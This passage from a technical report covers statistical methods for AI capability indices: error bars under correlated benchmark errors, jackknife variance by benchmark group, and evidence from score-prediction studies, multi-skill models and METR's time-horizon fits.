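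$$\sqrt{2/\nu}$$

The formula for the error bar doesn't depend on the number of benchmarks. For $\nu = 30$, the error bar is 26% whether the matrix covers five benchmarks or fifty. The formula works even when $\hat\Sigma$ has no inverse.

The quantity $w'\hat\Sigma w$ is the variance of one number per model. In the four-model example, the errors in the average readings had a variance of 0.16, the same value the full covariance matrix gives. Averaging first and then measuring the scatter includes the correlation, so there is no need to estimate it separately.

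The weights have to be fixed beforehand, or at least chosen without searching for a combination that varies little. Otherwise the error bars will be too narrow, as they are with feasible GLS.

This solves the problem almost completely for trends on an observed predictor, such as release date. If every model has all the scores, the analyst combines each model's scores with the fixed weights and regresses the result on release date. The residual is the weighted sum of the separate benchmarks' residuals, so the regression's ordinary standard error already allows for every correlation between benchmarks. Beck and Katz used the same principle when they kept ordinary least squares for their panels of countries and corrected only the standard errors.

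With missing scores, some models' estimates are noisier than others. If $r_m$ is a model's residual from the trend, $x_m$ its release date and $\bar x$ the average date, a robust estimate of the slope's variance is

$$\frac{\sum_m (x_m-\bar x)^2\,r_m^2}{\left[\sum_m (x_m-\bar x)^2\right]^2}$$

When some models are related, the analyst must also add up $(x_m-\bar x)\,r_m$ within each lab before squaring, so that ten similar models from one company don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence. This works poorly with few labs, because the estimated standard error tends to be too small and there are few degrees of freedom. Four labs leave at most three, so a 90% interval should extend at least 2.35 standard errors each way instead of 1.64.

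Altonji and Segal tested this kind of error bar. They kept equal weights, used the estimated covariance matrix only for the standard errors, and checked how often a test at the 10% level wrongly rejected the true value. In most of their simulations with 100 observations, the rate was slightly above 10%. The exceptions, where it was between 20% and 25%, used lognormal data, which contain occasional huge values. In the earnings data, the rate was typically about 12.5%. Resampling the observations gave no better results overall. When they instead used the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix as weights, the rate reached 93% in one case.

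Luettgau and colleagues object to averaging before fitting because, in their comparison of methods, averaging over repeated runs or subdomains discards variation and tends to produce overconfident estimates that generalise poorly. The criticism is fair when an analyst treats the averages as exact. A trend regression doesn't treat them as exact, because noise in a model's average moves it away from the line, and the standard error is calculated from those distances. But after averaging, the analyst can't tell how much of the scatter came from questions, runs or benchmarks.

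The robust standard error also does not account for bias from errors that rise with release date. If newer models have seen more leaked test questions, their scores are more inflated than older models' scores, and the regression overestimates progress.

### The error bar for a single model

The same trick fails for the capability of an individual model. The natural residuals are the differences between the model's scores and those its estimated capability predicts. But the estimate in step 3 is the value that makes their weighted sum zero:

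$$\sum_b \frac{\lambda_b}{\sigma_b^2}\left(y_{mb}-a_b-\lambda_b\hat\theta_m\right) = 0$$

So $w'\hat\Sigma w$ is zero for every model, whatever the true errors were. In the four-model example, model W's readings were 0.6 too high on A and 0.2 too high on B. Its estimated capability is therefore 0.4 too high, and its residuals are +0.2 and −0.2, which cancel. The capability estimate has absorbed all of the shared error, so the residuals contain no information about it.

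The scatter of estimated capabilities around a trend line gives an upper limit on the error variance, but the limit is usually too high to be useful because most of the scatter comes from real differences in capability.

A better approach is to see how much the estimate changes when the evidence changes. The analyst sorts the benchmarks into groups that are likely to share errors, such as maths, coding and computer use, and recomputes the capability with one whole group left out each time. The benchmark parameters stay fixed so that the scale doesn't move. With $k$ equally weighted groups, and $\hat\theta_{(-g)}$ for the estimate without group $g$, the estimated variance is

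$$\frac{k-1}{k}\sum_g\left(\hat\theta_{(-g)}-\bar\theta\right)^2$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average of the $k$ estimates. Statisticians call this the jackknife.

Suppose five groups give separate estimates of 148, 152, 150, 157 and 153 for a model. The overall estimate is 152. Leaving out one group at a time gives 153, 152, 152.5, 150.75 and 151.75, and the formula gives a variance of 2.3, or a standard error of 1.5. With only four degrees of freedom, a 90% interval extends 2.13 standard errors each way, so the result is 152 ± 3.2. The analyst could instead bootstrap by repeatedly drawing five groups at random with replacement, but with so few groups this understates the uncertainty, giving a standard error about 11% smaller.

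Five groups give a very rough variance estimate, with a relative standard error of about 70%. Averaging the jackknife variances of 30 models scored on the same benchmarks lowers this to about 13%, provided the models are independent and have similar error variances. To compare two models, the analyst can apply the jackknife to the difference between them, which cancels any errors they share.

Leaving out whole groups is essential. The next table shows the average variances each method gives for ten equally good benchmarks, each with an error variance of 1, grouped in five pairs. The independence formula here uses the true error variances.

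| Error correlations | True variance | Independence formula | Leaving out one benchmark | Leaving out one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 within pairs, 0 otherwise | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 within pairs, 0.2 otherwise | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 everywhere | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The group jackknife is right in the first row, where errors are correlated only within groups, but worse than the naive formula in the last row. In general it falls short by exactly the covariance between errors in different groups, because an error that raises a model's scores in every group doesn't make the groups differ. Such an error could come from training on leaked questions from many benchmarks, or from an unusually good or bad match between a model and the software that runs all the tests.

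Resampling the same scores cannot reveal such an error, so the analyst has to assume its size and add it to the variance. In the five-group example, suppose the error in a single benchmark's reading has a standard deviation of 5 points. A correlation of 0.1 between groups then adds 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 to the variance of 2.3, which raises the standard error from 1.5 to 2.2. Rerunning some models with different test software or on newly written questions would give the analyst a better basis for choosing that correlation.

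## What tests on AI benchmark data show

No published study seems to have compared the capability estimates from fitting the same AI benchmark scores with a diagonal and with a full error covariance matrix. The result would be hard to judge because nobody knows the AI models' true capabilities. The closest tests use estimated correlations to predict hidden scores, or compare simple and elaborate fits in other ways.

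### Predicting hidden scores

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, wanted to make evaluation cheaper by running a new model on a few benchmarks and predicting its other scores. Smola standardised the scores on each benchmark, estimated the matrix $R$ of correlations between benchmarks from most of the models, and predicted the hidden scores of the rest. If $z_A$ holds a model's standardised scores on the selected benchmarks, the prediction for benchmark $j$ is

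$$\hat z_j = R_{jA}\,(R_{AA} + 0.01\,I)^{-1} z_A$$

$R_{AA}$ contains the correlations among the selected benchmarks and $R_{jA}$ their correlations with benchmark $j$. The small term $0.01\,I$ keeps the inverse stable.

$R^2$ measures accuracy as the share of the variance in hidden scores that the predictions explain. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average of the earlier models, and a negative value is worse than that. If the estimated correlations were exact, they would determine the expected $R^2$. A larger gap between expected and realised $R^2$ therefore suggests that the estimated correlations are less reliable.

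The next table shows results for five benchmarks chosen one at a time to maximise the expected $R^2$. The last column uses five random benchmarks instead. All $R^2$ values are averages over 50 splits of the models.

| Scores | Models | Benchmarks | Cells filled | Expected R² | Realised R² | Realised R², random five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 | 57 | 100% | 0.921 | 0.920 | 0.890 |
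| MTEB (text-embedding tasks) | 263 | 56 | 77% | 0.85 | 0.790 | 0.744 |
| Nine merged leaderboards | 118 | 114 | 31% | 0.71 | 0.593 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress | 83 | 49 | 34% | 0.756 | −0.085 | 0.120 |

With thousands of models and no missing scores, the estimated correlations were almost exactly as good as they appeared. On BenchPress, a collection of scores from papers and model cards, they also appeared good but were no use for choosing benchmarks, since none of the six selection methods did significantly better than picking at random.

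Missing scores explain only a small part of the BenchPress failure. Many held-out models lacked scores on some of the selected benchmarks, but Smola calculates that these gaps in the data account for only 0.185 of the 0.842 gap. Most of the rest probably comes from error in the estimated correlations, although chance differences between the held-out models also contribute. On the merged leaderboards, by contrast, missing scores account for 0.103 of a gap of 0.116.

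This contrast is surprising because the two tables look about equally sparse. If the scores were spread at random, two benchmarks in either table would share fewer than a dozen models. But a leaderboard usually runs the same models on all its benchmarks, so pairs from the same leaderboard share many models. BenchPress also mixes scores from reports that used different evaluation settings.

The merged table also has an advantage that is less relevant to capability, because it includes individual MMLU subjects as separate benchmarks, which are easy to predict from one another. When Smola excluded a whole group of related benchmarks from the choice of five and then predicted that group, $R^2$ was only 0.303.

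On the merged leaderboards, using only a tenth of the models, about 12, reduced $R^2$ from 0.593 to 0.146, and five random benchmarks did almost as well at 0.142. On MMLU, where a tenth of the models is still 545, $R^2$ stayed at 0.919.

Smola also tested the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using another selection method called facility location, which scores a set of benchmarks by how strongly each benchmark in the table correlates with its closest match in the set. The five benchmarks it chose gave an $R^2$ of 0.475, significantly better than the 0.306 from five random ones. When Smola left out all of one developer's models and predicted their scores from other developers' models, the average $R^2$ was 0.369.

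Predicting the scores of later models was much harder. For models released from January 2025 onwards, facility location had an $R^2$ of 0.635, but most new models score higher than old ones, and a method can raise its $R^2$ by capturing that general rise. When the baseline was the new models' own average, its $R^2$ was −0.963, and no other method's was above zero. The correlations among older models helped little in predicting which newer models would do better on which benchmarks.

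### How this applies to capability estimates

The matrix $R$ describes scores, not errors, so an accurate prediction on MMLU may reflect only the large differences in capability among the 5,452 models. It doesn't show that modelling the errors would help.

The failure on BenchPress is more informative. An analyst who knows the loadings could use score correlations like Smola's to weight capability estimates. Smola's predictions required inverting only a five-by-five block of these correlations and still did worse than the average. A typical model in the 2025 index has about seven scores, so computing its weights would require inverting a slightly larger block.

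In another BenchPress result, facility location, which chooses benchmarks using only pairwise correlations and no inverse, had an $R^2$ of 0.053, compared with −0.085 for the method in the table. The difference was not significant (95% interval −0.292 to 0.568), so it doesn't establish that the simpler method is better. The comparison also doesn't test diagonal weights, because once the benchmarks are chosen, both methods use the same prediction formula, which includes the inverse.

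Changing how the correlations were estimated made a bigger difference. Smola's default for tables like BenchPress is the EM algorithm, which alternates between filling in missing scores and re-estimating the correlations until the changes become small. These are the BenchPress results with other settings:

| Estimate of the correlations | R², chosen five | R², random five |
|---|---|---|
| EM, default | −0.085 | 0.120 |
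| EM, run for longer | −0.159 | 0.083 |
| EM, stopped earlier | 0.147 | 0.150 |
| EM with 10% shrinkage | 0.124 | 0.183 |
| EM with 30% shrinkage | 0.182 | 0.195 |
| Each pair from its shared models | 0.301 | 0.230 |

Running the algorithm for longer made the predictions worse, which is typical of overfitting. Shrinkage helped, as the theory suggests for so few models. But on MMLU, where the correlations don't need shrinkage, 30% shrinkage lowered the $R^2$ of facility location from 0.919 to 0.882.

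The good result for pairwise estimates is unexpected because covariances from different groups of models can be inconsistent with one another. Smola repaired the matrix by replacing negative eigenvalues with a tiny positive number. Smola's formula also sets the correlation to zero for any pair of benchmarks with no models in common, which has an effect similar to shrinkage. All of this is tentative, because Smola tested changes for significance only for facility location, and none of the alternative settings made a significant difference there on BenchPress.

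The closest comparison to a choice between full and diagonal fits is between prediction formulas. HardImpute, a standard method for filling in missing table entries, models the scores with a few common components (at most five here) and treats everything else as independent noise. Smola's formula also uses any correlations that remain beyond those components. SoftImpute is a variant of HardImpute that shrinks the components. The table gives the $R^2$ for the five benchmarks selected using facility location.

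| Scores | All correlations | HardImpute | SoftImpute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.919 | 0.900 | 0.792 |
| MTEB | 0.767 | 0.716 | 0.691 |
| Nine merged leaderboards | 0.614 | 0.564 | 0.448 |
| BenchPress | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.179 |

Using all the correlations was significantly better than HardImpute only on MMLU, where the difference was 0.019. On BenchPress, neither alternative differed significantly from the full formula. So the leftover correlations had a small but clear benefit when thousands of models had complete scores, and no demonstrable benefit otherwise. Smola didn't include a fit with one capability and independent errors, which would be a simpler comparison than HardImpute.

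### Adding skills instead of correlations

Several researchers have dealt with correlated errors by adding skills to the statistical model and treating the remaining errors as independent. For example, the four-axis index from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab gives each AI model or group of humans four abilities, and gives each benchmark four positive loadings, one for each ability. Its data table has only about six scores per AI model or group from which to estimate the four abilities.

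The scores alone were not enough to identify the four abilities. The lab ran its sampling software several times from different starting points, and the runs ended with two different sets of axes. This can happen because it is often possible to mix the abilities together and adjust the loadings so that the predicted scores stay the same.

The lab then added two assumptions as priors. The first ranked the human groups, so that a domain expert, for example, is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything. With this prior alone, the runs still disagreed about the axes. The second was a mild expectation that each new release in a family of models improves on the last, by more if more time has passed. With both priors, all the runs found the same axes, which the lab named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering.

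Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently from the other six, mostly on the agentic axis, but fitted the scores equally well. The best AI models had probably passed the average human on fluid intelligence in the six runs, but had not in the other four.

The four-axis index was nevertheless much better at predicting scores left out of the fit. In leave-one-out cross-validation, it beat a one-axis index by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33, and beat the same four-axis index without the priors by 107 ± 18. Most of the gain therefore came from the extra axes, while the priors mainly helped to establish what those axes meant.

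This is good evidence that a statistical model with one capability and independent errors misses real structure in that table. But one capability is harder to fit to that table because it includes humans, who easily solve some abstract puzzles that AI models do poorly on, and do badly on science questions that AI models answer well. The gain might be much smaller in a table of AI models alone. Leaving out one score at a time also makes prediction easier than it would be for a new AI model, because the fit still includes the same model's other scores and those of its variants with different thinking effort.

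Modelling more skills doesn't necessarily help either. The lab tried a model in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the model did not converge. An intermediate version converged only under heavy constraints and predicted scores less well.

### Skills with a scaling law

Cai and colleagues built a similar structure around families of open models. A family here means models with the same design and training method but different sizes. Their equation for the skills of model $i$ in family $l$ is

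$$\theta_i^{(l)} = \alpha_l + \beta' x_i^{(l)}$$

where $\alpha_l$ holds the family's own strengths and $x_i^{(l)}$ contains the logarithms of the model's size and amount of training data, and their product. The strengths in $\alpha_l$ can be correlated across skills, so a family that is unusually good at one skill may tend to be good at another.

They fitted it to 12 benchmarks from the two versions of the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 168 models from 75 families in the first and 216 from 146 families in the second. The Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, improved sharply from one skill to three and levelled off after four, so they chose four. Four skills require 36 loadings and six correlations between skills, while a single capability with a full error covariance matrix would require 12 loadings and 66 error correlations.

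To test predictions, Cai and colleagues left out six AI models but kept smaller models from the same families in the data. Nearly all the 95% prediction intervals contained the actual scores. This is encouraging, but wide intervals are more likely to contain the actual scores, and the intervals for two of the benchmarks were wide. In this test, they also didn't compare their fit with one with fewer skills or one with correlated errors.

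The equation has no term for an individual model, so two models from the same family can differ in skill only through their size and training data. If one of them performed better than its family's pattern predicts for some other reason, its errors would be positive on many benchmarks at once, but the fit would treat them as independent. The families aren't fully independent either, because Cai and colleagues count a fine-tuned version, such as Llama 3 Instruct, as a separate family from its base model.

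Kearns applied a related design, the structured capabilities model, to the same AI models and 19 subtasks used for the residual correlations discussed earlier. It has five capabilities, all of which depend on model size, and each subtask has its own independent error variance. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.068. Federiakin's model, which has one factor and independent errors, had an RMSEA of 0.134 on the main benchmarks of the same leaderboard. The data differ, but the lower misfit is what one would expect if a few extra skills account for much of the correlation between errors.

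Kearns compared the model's predictions with those of an earlier method that uses principal components and therefore has no separate term for benchmark error. For each comparison, Kearns left out one subtask and estimated capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then related those capabilities to the lower 80% of scores on the omitted subtask and predicted the top 20%.

The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for model size alone. The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference between their average errors was not significant ($p$ = 0.64). About 70% of that difference came from a single subtask on working out the timing of events. Without that subtask, the averages would be 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for principal components.

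This comparison bears only on whether to include independent errors at all, because neither method estimates correlations between the errors that remain. Even on that question, the methods differ in other ways, since the structured model also uses size as a predictor and works with transformed scores, while the principal components come from the raw scores.

### Time horizons fitted in two stages

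METR's time horizons provide a comparison between estimating things in stages and estimating them jointly. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In the first stage, METR fits a separate curve for each model:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_m(\log h_m - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to complete the task, $h_m$ is the model's horizon, and the slope $\beta_m$ controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The second stage regresses the logarithm of the horizon on release date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version as the same method with a larger set of about 230 tasks.

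The trend hardly depends on which set of tasks METR uses. For models going back to GPT-2 in 2019, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days with the original tasks, and the same doubling time when it used the new tasks for all but the earliest models.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* replaced the two stages with one Bayesian fit that estimates the difficulty of every task, the ability of every model and the trend in ability together. A task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. For the more recent models, the joint fit gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). The two-stage method gives about four months, so joint estimation made little difference to the trend.

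Four trend shapes, including steady exponential growth and growth that speeds up, fitted almost equally well, but their forecasts differed substantially. The 95% interval for reaching a horizon of 125 human years was June 2031 to October 2033 under exponential growth, and July 2028 to March 2032 under a quadratic trend.

The joint fit did give very different answers about reliability. METR originally estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% success. The joint fit gave 0.8 minutes for a random task of a given length, because some tasks are much harder than their length suggests. In the discussion below the post, a statistician who works with METR described another joint Bayesian fit that moved the estimates in the opposite direction, with 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's.

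The statistician suggested a likely reason. METR has timed human attempts at some tasks but has only guessed the human time for others. The post uses one scatter parameter for both kinds, so it treats errors in the guesses as real variation in difficulty. The statistician's own fit handled the two kinds separately. In this case, the assumptions about error mattered more than whether the fit was joint.

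### Shared errors and pooled parameters

Errors in the human times are also shared across models, because every model attempts the same tasks. METR's error bars do not include these errors. In a March 2026 note, METR estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. A rough correction for this noise lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but had little effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5. A shared error can therefore distort the trend if its effect grows with capability. METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

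The same note reports tests of other ways of fitting the curves. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most results stayed within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction.

One reason for this sensitivity is that each model's curve has its own slope. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

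METR compared the alternatives by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The best predictions came from a curve with the same slope for every model. Models can differ in how quickly their success rate falls as tasks get longer, but estimating a separate slope for each one added enough noise to make the predictions worse. Estimating error correlations involves the same trade-off, although METR's comparison used results on individual tasks and did not test a benchmark error covariance.

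Some tables have too few scores to estimate even a separate error variance for each benchmark. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, estimates capability from many benchmarks. When each benchmark had its own error variance, the estimated variances collapsed toward zero on benchmarks with few scores. This can happen because a handful of scores can be fitted almost exactly, and the benchmark then gets enormous weight. The index therefore uses one error standard deviation for all benchmarks, 0.449 on the log-odds scale, so that a benchmark's weight depends only on how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.
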